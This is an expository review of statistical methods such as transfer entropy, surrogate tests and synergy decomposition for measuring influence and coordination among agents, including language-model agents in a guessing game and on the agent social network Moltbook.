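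James and colleagues' example with three series shows a bigger problem. A and B move at random, and C cooperates if the two made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Changing either A's or B's move would change C's next move, yet the transfer entropy from each of them to C is zero. A network drawn from these values would show three unconnected agents. Conditioning on B's past raises A's value to 1 bit, and conditioning on A's past does the same for B. The two values add up to 2 bits, although C's move contains only 1. James and colleagues say directed information has the same flaws. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, but not as the amount of information that flowed between agents.

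### When behavior drifts

As with mutual information, researchers test transfer entropy against shuffled records, called surrogates, usually at the 5% significance level. Drifting behavior can cause false positives here too. Suppose two agents that never interact each cooperate 90% of the time in the first half of a long game and 10% in the second. A's last move then helps predict B's next move because it indicates which half they are in. With k = l = 1, the transfer entropy is 0.09 bits in each direction. Shuffling A's moves across the whole game removes this information from the surrogates, so the test result wrongly indicates influence.

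Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the usual test detects influence that isn't there. Their agents were simple programs that learn by trial and reward, not language models. Each agent chose at random at first, then less and less often, until random choices leveled off at 2% around round 7,800 of 12,000. They then paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other, and tested 2,000 pairs in each of two games. A sound test would have flagged about 5% of the pairs as showing influence. The usual test flagged 100% in a social dilemma and 99.95% in a coordination game.

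The test still flagged 100% of pairs when each agent had its own rate of change. Learning is not necessary for this failure, since simulated coin flips also produced 100% when the chance of heads drifted, but only 5.8% when it stayed fixed at the same overall average. Another common kind of surrogate shifts A's whole series in time, which preserves the order of its moves. Using this surrogate still flagged 100% and 98.2% of the pairs, because shifting also matches A's early moves with B's late ones.

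Three remedies did much better. The table gives the share of unrelated pairs that each one flagged, by game and by the number of learning agents in each run:

| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner | Coordination game, four learners | Social dilemma, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 11.80% | 8.20% |
| Shuffle only within blocks of 375 rounds | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |
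| Shuffle within blocks and condition on the block | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |

Dropping the early rounds works only if behavior has settled by the time the remaining rounds begin. In the coordination game, only 57% of the remaining series passed a test for steady behavior. Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, which keeps the slow drift in the surrogates, so the drift no longer distinguishes the real record from them. With four learners in the social dilemma, however, all three remedies flagged too many pairs.

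A test that rarely gives false alarms may also miss real links. To check this, Papadopoulos and Psannis replaced some of B's moves with A's previous move. In the social dilemma, with 4% of moves replaced, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, adding conditioning detected 58%, and dropping the early rounds detected 48.5%. With 1% replaced, no remedy detected more than 18%, even though the full records had 12,000 rounds. The untreated test flagged every pair, linked or not. Shuffling within blocks also leaves any slow influence in the surrogates, so it can miss that influence. When the real influence came from an agent whose behavior changed gradually, shuffling within blocks detected 43% of the links, and dropping the early rounds detected 57.5%.

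Language model agents usually have no schedule of random choices, but their behavior may still drift as their context fills up or the last round approaches. Their games are also far too short to divide into blocks of hundreds of rounds. A more practical method is to play the same game many times, estimate transfer entropy across games separately for each round, and build the surrogates by pairing agents from different games. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried this with 50 runs of the social dilemma and 30 of the coordination game, and it flagged 1 of 30 and 2 of 30 unrelated pairs, respectively. Thirty tests are too few to establish the error rate, but the method avoids the problem of drift because it never mixes early rounds with late ones.

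### Predicting the next message

For conversations, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model's predictions instead of counts, and so avoid sorting messages into categories. Their *semantic transfer entropy* from A to B is the average of

log₂ p(B's next message | B's past, A's past, Z) − log₂ p(B's next message | B's past, Z),

where Z is everything the other participants have written. They divide the result by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in B's message.

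To compute transfer entropy, Goodall and colleagues feed the transcript to a small open model and record the probability it gives to each token that B actually wrote. They then repeat this while preventing the model from using A's recent messages when it predicts B's. If the model gives the word "blight" in B's reply a probability of 1/4 with A's messages and 1/64 without them, the word contributes log₂ 16, or 4 bits. They block access to A's messages instead of deleting them because deletion would also change how the model processes everything written afterwards.

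Goodall and colleagues applied the measure to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. It averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction, and it was higher from the persuader in 98% of the conversations. In recorded counseling sessions, the value from therapist to client was 1.62 in 23 sessions that experts considered poor and 0.76 in 110 good ones. They suggest that poor therapists steer the conversation while good ones follow the client. A high value therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better exchange. It also doesn't necessarily mean that the listener changed their mind, because a direct question makes even a polite refusal easier to predict.

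Another test used 3,000 artificial conversations between speakers described as either rigid or flexible. Messages from flexible speakers had a semantic transfer entropy of 0.52 bits per token to the other speaker's next message, compared with 0.46 for rigid speakers. The listener's rigidity made no detectable difference, which is surprising for a measure of response because the prompt defined rigidity as difficulty in changing one's thinking when faced with new information. Perhaps the rigid speakers still answered every point, if only to reject it. GPT-5-nano wrote both sides of each conversation in a single request, so these conversations did not involve interacting agents.

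The main results had the same direction with three estimating models, but the values differed. For flexible speakers addressing rigid ones, they ranged from 0.39 to 0.51 bits per token, so values are comparable only when they come from the same model. A common cause can also make agents appear to influence each other. If two agents' standing instructions both mention tomatoes and the estimating model is given only their chat, A's remarks about tomatoes make B's more predictable even if B never reads them. Giving the model both agents' instructions as well should remove much of this effect.

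Only one study so far, *CASPIAN* (2026), appears to have applied transfer entropy directly to language model agents. It uses a conditional version on the logs of agent teams to trace how attacks spread from one agent to another.

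## Testing whether a group is more than its members

When agent C cooperated only if A and B had just made the same move, the transfer entropy from A or B alone to C was zero. C's rule is a form of exclusive-or, a function whose output depends only on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ. With random inputs, each input alone provides 0 bits of information about the output, but the two together provide 1 bit. Measures that compare agents two at a time can therefore miss the dependence. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which looks for alliances in a network of pairwise mutual information, lists this as a limitation.

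### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources carry about a target into parts. Suppose the sources are two agents' votes and the target is whether a project gets funding. Information is unique to one agent if only that agent's vote carries it, for instance because that vote alone decides. It is redundant if either vote would supply it, as when the agents always vote alike and the funding follows. It is synergistic if it takes both votes to get it, as with exclusive-or. The parts add up to the whole:

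I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn.

The first source alone carries Red + Un₁, and the second alone carries Red + Un₂. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts. Subtracting the two separate amounts from the joint information gives only Syn − Red, which is zero whenever redundancy equals synergy.

Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy. For each outcome y, they take whichever source provides less information about it, and then average over outcomes:

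Red = Σ p(y) min[I(y; X₁), I(y; X₂)], with I(y; X₁) = Σ p(x₁ | y) log₂ [p(y | x₁) / p(y)].

A simpler definition of redundancy is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Suppose the project needs both votes, and each agent votes yes at random half the time. The outcome then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and each vote alone provides 0.31 bits about it. Both definitions put the redundancy at 0.31 bits, which leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

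The number of parts grows quickly with the number of sources, from 18 for three sources to more than 5 × 10²² for eight. Researchers therefore usually analyze pairs or triplets of agents, but this can also miss structure that involves more agents. For example, if an outcome depends on whether an odd number of three agents cooperated, knowing what any two of them did doesn't help predict it.

### A guessing game without contact

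The main application to language model agents is *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, October 2025). In each round, every agent in a group names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, each agent learns only that the sum was "too high" or "too low". The agents never see each other's guesses and don't know the size of the group. Each agent's prompt lists its own past guesses and the feedback from each round.

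Riedl's project page for *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains why it is hard for a group's guesses to add up to a target. If ten agents with a target of 55 all guess 5, the sum is 50, and if they all then guess 6, it is 60. Agents that reason identically can go back and forth like this forever, so some must guess higher than others. In 7,150 preliminary games, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, from 0 to 1 raised the odds by about 50%, because randomness alone makes identical agents differ.

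In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. All three recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The plain prompt added nothing else. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third, here called the others prompt, included a persona and told the agent to consider, as a secondary approach, what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to complement them.

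### Three criteria and two shuffles

Riedl first subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess, so an agent's value Xₖ is how far its guess was above or below that share. The group's error V is the sum of these values. Riedl then reduces each variable to "high" or "low" and uses three criteria to test for synergy between one round, t, and the next.

The practical criterion asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than all the agents do when one adds up their separate contributions:

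S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

A positive S indicates synergy, but a negative S is inconclusive because the sum counts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. For example, if ten agents alternate in lockstep, the first term is 1 bit and the sum is 10 bits, so S is −9 bits.

For each pair of agents, emergence capacity is the synergistic information that their current guesses carry about their next two guesses taken together. Calculating it does not require a measure of group performance. Riedl uses the median over all pairs.

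The coalition test uses triplets of agents. I₃ is the information that the three agents' current guesses carry about the group's next error. G₃ is I₃ minus the same quantity for the most informative pair among the three, so it measures the information the third agent adds.

Short games inflate the estimates of emergence capacity, I₃ and G₃, but lower the practical criterion, which subtracts ten overestimated terms from one. To account for these biases, Riedl compares each estimate with estimates from shuffled data. In a table with one row per round and one column per agent, the row shuffle randomly reassigns each round's ten guesses among the agents. This keeps the group's total the same but removes any lasting roles, such as that of an agent that always guesses low. The column shuffle rearranges the data in time to break the coordination between agents from round to round. Riedl's two descriptions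 of this shuffle differ in an important way. The main text says that it preserves each agent's own dynamics, but the appendix describes moving short blocks of whole rounds for all agents at once.

### Results with GPT-4.1 and other models

Riedl found synergy with all three prompts, though not by every test:

| Result | Plain | Persona | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above shuffled data, p-value | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
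| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Emergence capacity with three categories instead of two, p-value | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 |

Emergence capacity was weakest with the prompt that told agents to think about each other, and with three categories there was no sign of it. These figures don't support the claim on the project page that both criteria were significantly elevated with this prompt.

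In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) report that I₃, scaled by the entropy of the group's error, was clearly above zero with the others prompt (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴) but indistinguishable from zero with the plain and persona prompts. G₃ was above zero with all three prompts, and it was lower with the others prompt than with the plain one. Agents' guesses differed from each other more consistently with the persona prompt than with the plain one, and most consistently with the others prompt.

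None of this made a significant difference to how often groups won. Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success. Neither did alone, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), with each extra unit of redundancy multiplying the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of winning by about 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both a shared direction and different contributions. This is plausible for a game that identical agents can hardly win, but the evidence is correlational because Riedl did not vary synergy or redundancy directly. In addition, 23% of the games ended before round ten and so had no values for either measure. Riedl reweighted the remaining games to compensate.

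Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The p-values in this table combine all groups of a model:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with plain prompt | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Success with persona prompt | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Success with others prompt | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Practical criterion | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.662 | 0.0002 |
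| Emergence capacity | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| I₃ | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |
| G₃ | 1.000 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The criteria often give different results, and those results don't track success. Gemini's groups won most often but showed no combined evidence on the practical criterion. Llama 8B's groups nearly always lost, yet 15.8% of them had a significant I₃, compared with 2% of GPT-4.1's. Riedl attributes this to Llama's agents repeatedly overshooting together, which made the group's next error easy to predict. A high I₃ can therefore mean that a group is stuck.

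### Few significant groups, one significant total

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the 600 GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce 5%. Yet the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. Both can be true, because the combined test uses all the p-values and not just the small ones. Riedl used Fisher's method, which computes

−2 Σ ln p

and compares it with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom per group. Suppose all 600 groups had a p-value of exactly 0.25. Not one of them would be significant, but the sum would be 1,664 where chance gives about 1,200, and the combined p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

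Riedl's appendix suggests that something like this happened. In three-quarters of the groups, the practical criterion was at least 0.105 bits above the median of its shuffles, and the typical excess was 0.187 bits. Each game is short, so its shuffled values vary widely, and an excess of that size is rarely significant in a single game. Six hundred small excesses in the same direction are stronger evidence when taken together.

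The combined result is therefore good evidence that the real games differ from the shuffled ones, but it is evidence of synergy only if the shuffle removes nothing except coordination. Fisher's method assumes that without a real effect, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the shuffle removes something else, all 600 p-values shift slightly in the same direction, and combining them makes that slight shift overwhelmingly significant, a problem that would get worse with more groups.

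About 3.3% of Llama 8B's groups had a p-value below 0.05, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value for all the Llama 8B groups was 1. A combined value that close to 1 is as unlikely by chance as one that close to 0, so the real games scored systematically lower than the shuffled ones. This is probably because agents that overshoot together are redundant and the criterion subtracts their information ten times. The order of the rounds can evidently raise or lower the score.

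The result for GPT-4.1 also weakens when the analysis uses less of each game. With only the first 15 rounds, the combined p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. With only the first 10 rounds, the "others" prompt was the only one that gave a significant result (p = 0.028).

### Positive scores without interaction

Suppose three agents never interact and get no feedback. Each repeats its last choice 90% of the time and switches otherwise, and V is the majority choice. The practical criterion is then 0.07 bits, emergence capacity is 0.53 bits and G₃ is 0.19 bits. All three measures are positive, although no agent affects another.

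Emergence capacity is wrong here because of how it defines redundancy. Each agent's current choice carries 0.53 bits about the pair's next choices, all of it about that agent's own next choice. Both definitions of redundancy that Riedl uses treat equal amounts of information as shared, even when the information is about different things. They therefore count 0.53 bits as redundant and none as unique. Since the pair carries 1.06 bits in total, the remaining 0.53 bits are counted as synergy.

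In the pair from the section on transfer entropy, A flips a coin each round and B repeats A's last move 90% of the time. B responds to A, but all of the information about the next round comes from A's choice alone, so it is unique to A and emergence capacity is zero.

A suitable shuffle would catch the false positive. Shifting each agent's series in time separately would preserve the three isolated agents' habits, so the shuffled data would score about as high as the original. Riedl's main text describes this shuffle, but the procedure in the appendix moves whole rounds for all agents at once, which also breaks the link between an agent's own successive choices. The shuffled scores then drop, and the isolated agents look like a group with synergy. Riedl also removes each agent's linear trend, but that doesn't remove an agent's tendency to stay near its last guess.

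Real agents in this game are likely to have such a tendency, because each prompt lists the agent's own past guesses and recommends narrowing the range step by step. Qwen3's agents often got stuck in endless reasoning about inconsistent feedback, so Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they found themselves re-evaluating it more than once. This line gave them another reason to have the tendency, and it may partly explain why Qwen3 showed by far the strongest evidence of emergence capacity of the four additional models, with p-values around 10⁻¹⁰ for every prompt.

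The agents in Riedl's game are connected only through the feedback. If a change in one agent's guess moves the sum from too low to too high, every agent reads a different word before the next round. Most changes to a single guess don't change the feedback, so they don't affect the other agents. The feedback is also a common cause, since all ten agents read the same word and adjust at the same time.

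Reacting to feedback can also produce a positive score, and a stronger reaction can produce a lower one. If three agents each independently go against the majority's last choice with a probability of 60%, the practical criterion is 0.013 bits. At 90%, it falls to −0.66 bits because the agents mostly do the same thing.

Riedl compares the groups with a baseline of agents that react to feedback without coordinating, by mechanically carrying out binary search. Subtracting their behavior leaves a positive result. But these agents are identical and never deviate from the search, so they can't show how high a group of varied, noisy agents would score by following the feedback alone. A better control would give each agent the feedback from a different group with the same target. The agents would still read "too high" and "too low", but none could affect another.

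The others prompt provides the best evidence of a real change. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the prompt must have caused the rise in I₃. But that doesn't show that the agents responded to each other. One agent explained that if anyone else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". It was complementing agents it had imagined, and given the same feedback, it would have reasoned the same way whatever the others had actually guessed.

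### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that AI researchers should stop using "emergence" and "synergy" as loose praise. One paper uses the words for interactions between parts of a neural network, another for a team of agents that beats a single agent, and a third for a person who does better with an AI system than without it. Such claims can't be compared or properly disputed. Riedl and Rosas propose that behavior should count as emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Critics can test claims against this definition, which also separates agents that duplicate each other from agents whose contributions matter only in combination.

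They don't think every study needs the full calculation. They think simpler measures remain useful and that the decomposition mainly clarifies what those measures capture. This modest claim is convincing. Synergy is less convincing as the test of whether a group is more than its members, because the result depends on choices that the theory doesn't settle.

Rival definitions of redundancy are the most serious problem. In the project that needs two votes, the definitions used by Riedl give 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas's own appendix gets 0.31 bits for the same case by measuring how much a signal can reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either vote. For the agents that merely repeat themselves, the choice of definition determines whether there is any synergy at all. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) discusses a measure in which unique information depends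 only on how each source relates to the target separately. By that measure, each agent's 0.53 bits are unique and the synergy is zero, which is surely the better answer.

The definitions disagree even about exclusive-or. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) finds a form of redundancy there as well, although it cancels out and leaves 1 bit of synergy. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information* (Chicharro and Panzeri, 2016) shows that in the standard framework, the amounts of unique and synergistic information depend on the choice of decomposition. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the requirements behind the rival definitions contradict each other and conclude that no definition is best for every purpose. They recommend reporting a second measure that can disagree with the first. Riedl's two definitions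 of redundancy do not meet this standard in the case that matters most here, because both give 0.53 bits for agents with no contact.

Coarse categories are another weakness. Reducing each guess to "high" or "low" discards most of the information about the game, and Riedl notes that the cutoff can itself create apparent synergy. Finer categories need more data. Emergence capacity requires estimating the frequencies of 16 combinations for each pair of agents with two categories and 81 with three, but fifteen rounds provide only 14 observations. When Riedl switched to three categories, the share of groups with significant emergence capacity fell from 32% to 20%.

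All of the evidence on groups of agents also comes from one game. Riedl chose it because agents nearly always have to differ to win, which makes it a good place to look for synergy but a poor basis for generalizing. The game is scored by a sum, and sums produce synergy even when agents act independently. If two agents each flip a fair coin and the outcome is the number of heads, each coin carries 0.5 bits of information about the outcome, but the two together carry 1.5 bits rather than 1.

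*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) instead judges a group by its results, calling it collectively intelligent if it outperforms independent agents that use the same number of tokens. In the strongest case, the group also solves more problems than one could by always picking the best independent answer. This criterion avoids the dispute over redundancy, but it requires a task that agents can attempt alone, so it can't be applied to Riedl's game.

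Riedl and Rosas's guidelines already include much of what a skeptic would ask for. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in observed data does not establish a causal effect, and that complex joint behavior does not prove that a complex joint mechanism produced it. They also recommend first trying any method on artificial cases with known answers, including one in which two sources each carry separate information, as two agents that only repeat themselves do.

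## What the records of an agent-only social network show

Moltbook is a social network for agents that opened in late January 2026. Nobody sets the agents a task there, whereas Riedl's agents played a game that a researcher had designed. As on Reddit, agents write posts in topic-based communities ("submolts"), comment on each other's posts, reply to comments and vote. People are only supposed to watch. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) counted 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments from about 184,000 agents by July 31, 2026. Several groups of researchers have used the site's logs to measure whether the agents respond to each other.

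### What the logs leave out

The logs contain the text, author, time, community and votes for each post and comment, but not what each agent read. This is a serious gap, because one agent can affect another only through the text in the other's context. An agent that comments on a post has presumably read it, but it may also have read fifty others. The logs also omit each agent's model, standing instructions and memory. Without the full contexts, nobody can replay a decision with one message changed. Researchers disagree on whether the agents remember earlier visits. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists memory among the features that set Moltbook's agents apart, while *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents as having no persistent memory between sessions.

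An agent may also comment just because its schedule prompts it to. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that wakes them at regular intervals. From February 5, the interval was 30 minutes. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and possibly commenting or posting. Among posts that get comments, the median time to the first comment is 55 seconds.

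Every agent downloads the same checklist, so the checklist is a common cause of their behavior. Around March 1, a new version added an instruction not to post just because it had been a while, and posts per day fell by 48% over the next few days. From the logs alone, it would look as if agents were posting less because others were.

People also steer the agents, though nobody knows how often. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents registered at the time. Four agent accounts wrote 32% of the 405,707 comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on February 5. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person controlled all four. A few such accounts can dominate any average over comments.

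Li used the timing of posts to look for human prompting, dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts by their mean. An agent on a fixed schedule should score near 0, and Li took scores above 1 as a sign that a person was intervening. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts, 37% scored above 1. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found similarly irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents and attributed it to automated scripts, because many of the actions came less than a second apart. No person types that fast, so irregular timing alone isn't evidence of a person. An outage can also produce a high score. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and an agent with ten intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.5 unless the calculation leaves out the gap.

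### Whether a comment fits its post

If a comment would fit any post equally well, the agent that wrote it probably didn't respond to the one above it. Shekkizhar and Earle turned this idea into a measure called specificity. They first remove common words such as "the" and compute the overlap between comment c and post p:

J(c, p) = (number of different words in both) / (number of different words in either).

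They then subtract the comment's average overlap with ten random posts:

Specificity = J(c, p) − average of J(c, random post).

Suppose a post reads "Tomatoes in bed four have blight, pull them out today?" Removing common words leaves six: tomatoes, bed, four, blight, pull and today. The comment "Pull the tomatoes before the rain, then burn them" leaves four, two of which are in the post. Together the texts contain eight different words, so the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. If the comment's average overlap with random posts is 0.01, its specificity is 0.25 − 0.01, or 0.24. The comment "What a wonderful example of people who care" shares no words with the post, so its specificity is about zero. "Yes, get rid of the diseased plants" also scores about zero, although it clearly answers the post.

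Shekkizhar and Earle collected 3.5 million comments from Moltbook's first three weeks and computed specificity for about 50,000 of them. In 65% of these comments, no shared vocabulary distinguished the comment's own post from random posts, and 56% shared no content words with their post at all. To catch paraphrases, the researchers repeated the comparison with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Of the comments without shared content words, 29% (about 16% of the whole sample) were meaningfully closer to their own post than to random ones. The rest, about 40% of the sample, did not fit their post by either measure.

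Specificity may be positive only because comments and posts share a topic. The random posts can come from anywhere on Moltbook, so an agent that always talks about gardening in a gardening community would score above zero even if it ignored every post. Comparing with random posts from the same community and day would be stricter. Conversely, a short "I disagree" may depend entirely on the post and still score low. Shekkizhar and Earle didn't apply the measure to comments by people, so the 65% isn't evidence that agents are less attentive than Reddit users, who also write many generic comments.

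The overlap means little without the comparison to random posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another, and interpret this as an almost complete lack of topical response. But a short comment can't have a high overlap with a long post. If a comment has ten content words and all of them appear in a post with a hundred, the overlap is only 10%.

Shekkizhar and Earle also measured how quickly a discussion runs out of new material, which they call information saturation. For each comment, they computed the share of its words that had not appeared in any earlier comment on the same post. The average was 82% for the second comment, 45% for the tenth, 32% for the fifteenth and 10% for the thirtieth. They conclude that later agents mostly repeat what others have already written. This may be true, but the decline isn't evidence that the agents ignore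 each other. The share of new words falls in any discussion as more words are used, and it should fall faster if the participants answer each other, because answers reuse words. Using this curve to measure responsiveness would require comparing it with the curve for artificial threads made of comments that agents wrote separately on the same topic.

Agents engaged more when they replied to another comment. These nested replies made up only 5% of comments, and the rest responded directly to a post. Nested replies had an average overlap of 0.095 with the comment above them, compared with 0.024 between top-level comments and their posts. Part of this difference arises because comments are typically shorter than posts. However, only 27% of nested replies had no words in common with the comment above, compared with 56% of top-level comments and their posts, even though a shorter text offers fewer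 words to share. Shekkizhar and Earle suggest that having a specific message to answer brings out the turn-by-turn dialogue that language models are trained for. They also note that the agents that use the reply function may be more sophisticated.

### Language models as judges

Shekkizhar and Earle had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the responsiveness of 2,000 comments from 1 to 5, because counting words can't show whether a comment addresses a post's argument. The average rating was 1.85. Claude classified 28% of the comments as spam, 22% as off-topic and 13% as substantive.

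The 1.85 is the average for a sample of 500 comments with high specificity, 1,000 with zero specificity and 500 with negative specificity, not for Moltbook as a whole. These proportions need not match those on the site, and a different mix would give a different overall score, since the high-specificity comments averaged 3.29 and the zero-specificity comments 1.38. That gap also shows that the ratings and the word counts mostly agree.

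A second judge, Claude Opus 4.5, put 66.5% of a subset of 200 comments in the same category as the first. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa takes into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.557, which implies the judges would have agreed on about 24% of comments by chance. The rank correlation between their responsiveness ratings was 0.62. This agreement is moderate and probably overstates the judges' accuracy, because both judges are models from the same company, and such models tend to share mistakes.

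Two judge models from different companies agreed more closely than this on a simple question, but less closely on harder ones. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) had Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet label Moltbook posts in which agents speak for AI agents as a group. Kappa was 0.72 for whether a post refers to agents as a group, but 0.41 for whether it makes a claim about what they are owed or threatened by. Kappa was 0.37 for the combined label, "strong claim", and Claude gave the same label to only 19 of the 50 posts that Qwen had labeled this way.

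Neither study compared its model judges with human raters. Cha and Kim had planned to use a hand-coded set but replaced it with the second model. Shekkizhar and Earle cite earlier research in which model judges agreed well with people, but that research was not about Moltbook. The closest thing to an outside check is in *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). When describing groups of posts, its judge correctly identified those that consisted of commands for trading a token, which a simple text search can verify. Recognizing such commands is much easier than deciding whether a comment answers a post, so the figure of 1.85 still needs to be checked against human ratings.

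### Who answers whom

In a conversation, an agent that receives a comment should sometimes comment back. Reciprocity is the share of links that run in both directions:

r = 2 × (pairs of agents that commented on each other) / (all links),

where there is a link from A to B if A has ever commented on something B wrote. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,151,825 links and 18,855 mutual pairs, which gives 3.3%. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found a much higher value in the first few days:

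| Study | Period in 2026 | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 19.7% |
| Li | To early February | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | To February 28 | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | To March 9 | 3.3% |

The results differ partly because Holtz counted replies to comments as well as comments on posts, while Li counted only comments on posts. Holtz's data also come from a time when there were only about 6,000 active agents, and two agents are more likely to meet again in a small population.

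All of these values are far above chance. If the links in Holtz's network ran between random agents, reciprocity would be about 0.2%, the share of all possible links that exist. Reciprocity in Li's network is about 80 times the value expected by chance. Some of the excess must come from agents that comment on almost everything and so return comments by accident. Comparing each network with a null model that keeps each agent's number of links but randomizes which agents they connect would show how much of the excess remains after accounting for this.

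Comparisons with people are less clear than they look. Holtz cites reciprocity of 30% to 70% on some human networks, and Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22% for Twitter. But the Twitter figure measures mutual follows, and following someone back takes much less effort than answering them.

Threads on Moltbook are also shallow. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and the deepest thread had five levels, whereas Reddit threads commonly reach ten or more when a conversation develops. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of threads, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30% to 40% of their own threads. The Moltbook figures probably understate depth somewhat, because the site's interface doesn't give access to all nested comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues could fully retrieve only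 about 7,000 of the busiest threads.

The checklist explains part of this. Until about March 1, it had no instruction for agents to look for replies to their own posts, and an agent can't respond to a reply it never sees, even if it would have answered. The new version made replying the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7% in the first four days. Zerhoudi and colleagues think the change needed more time to have an effect. If so, the effect was unusually slow, since the same version reduced the number of posts almost at once.

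Di Ciocco and colleagues made the closest comparison between agents and people, comparing Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create communities. They looked at groups of three users connected by comments. On Moltbook, the typical pattern was one agent commenting on two others who neither answered nor commented on each other. Patterns in which users commented on each other were more common on Reddit.

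This comparison doesn't account for how much each user writes. About 45,500 agents wrote an average of 390 comments each on Moltbook, while about 50,400 people wrote an average of 62 each on Reddit. Agents that comment this much will produce many one-to-many patterns even if they answer everyone who addresses them. The difference in reciprocity may well be real, but part of the difference in patterns comes from the number of comments each user writes.

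### Whether contact changes later posts

A comment can fit its post perfectly and still leave no trace in what the agent does next. To look for lasting influence, Li, Li and Zhou used an event study, which compares behavior before and after an event. The event here is that an agent comments on a post. They took, for example, the agent's last 20 posts before the comment and its first 20 afterwards, and used embeddings to measure how similar each was to the target post:

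Δ = average similarity after − average similarity before.

If the average similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.23, Δ is 0.03 and the agent has moved towards the post. But all agents may have moved towards it, for instance because it was about that day's news. Li, Li and Zhou therefore repeated the calculation with random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. Both sets of values centered on zero and largely overlapped. The result was the same when they compared word sequences instead of meanings.

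Their second test asks whether agents learn from votes. It divides an agent's posts into consecutive windows of, say, ten and picks out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. It then measures whether the next window moves towards the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones:

Net progress = change in distance to the low-scoring posts − change in distance to the high-scoring posts.

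If the distance to the low-scoring posts grows by 0.03 and the distance to the high-scoring posts shrinks by 0.04, net progress is 0.07. For comparison, Li, Li and Zhou shuffled the scores within each window. Net progress centered on zero in both the real and shuffled data, and the two sets of values overlapped almost perfectly. They conclude that agents on Moltbook interact without influencing each other.

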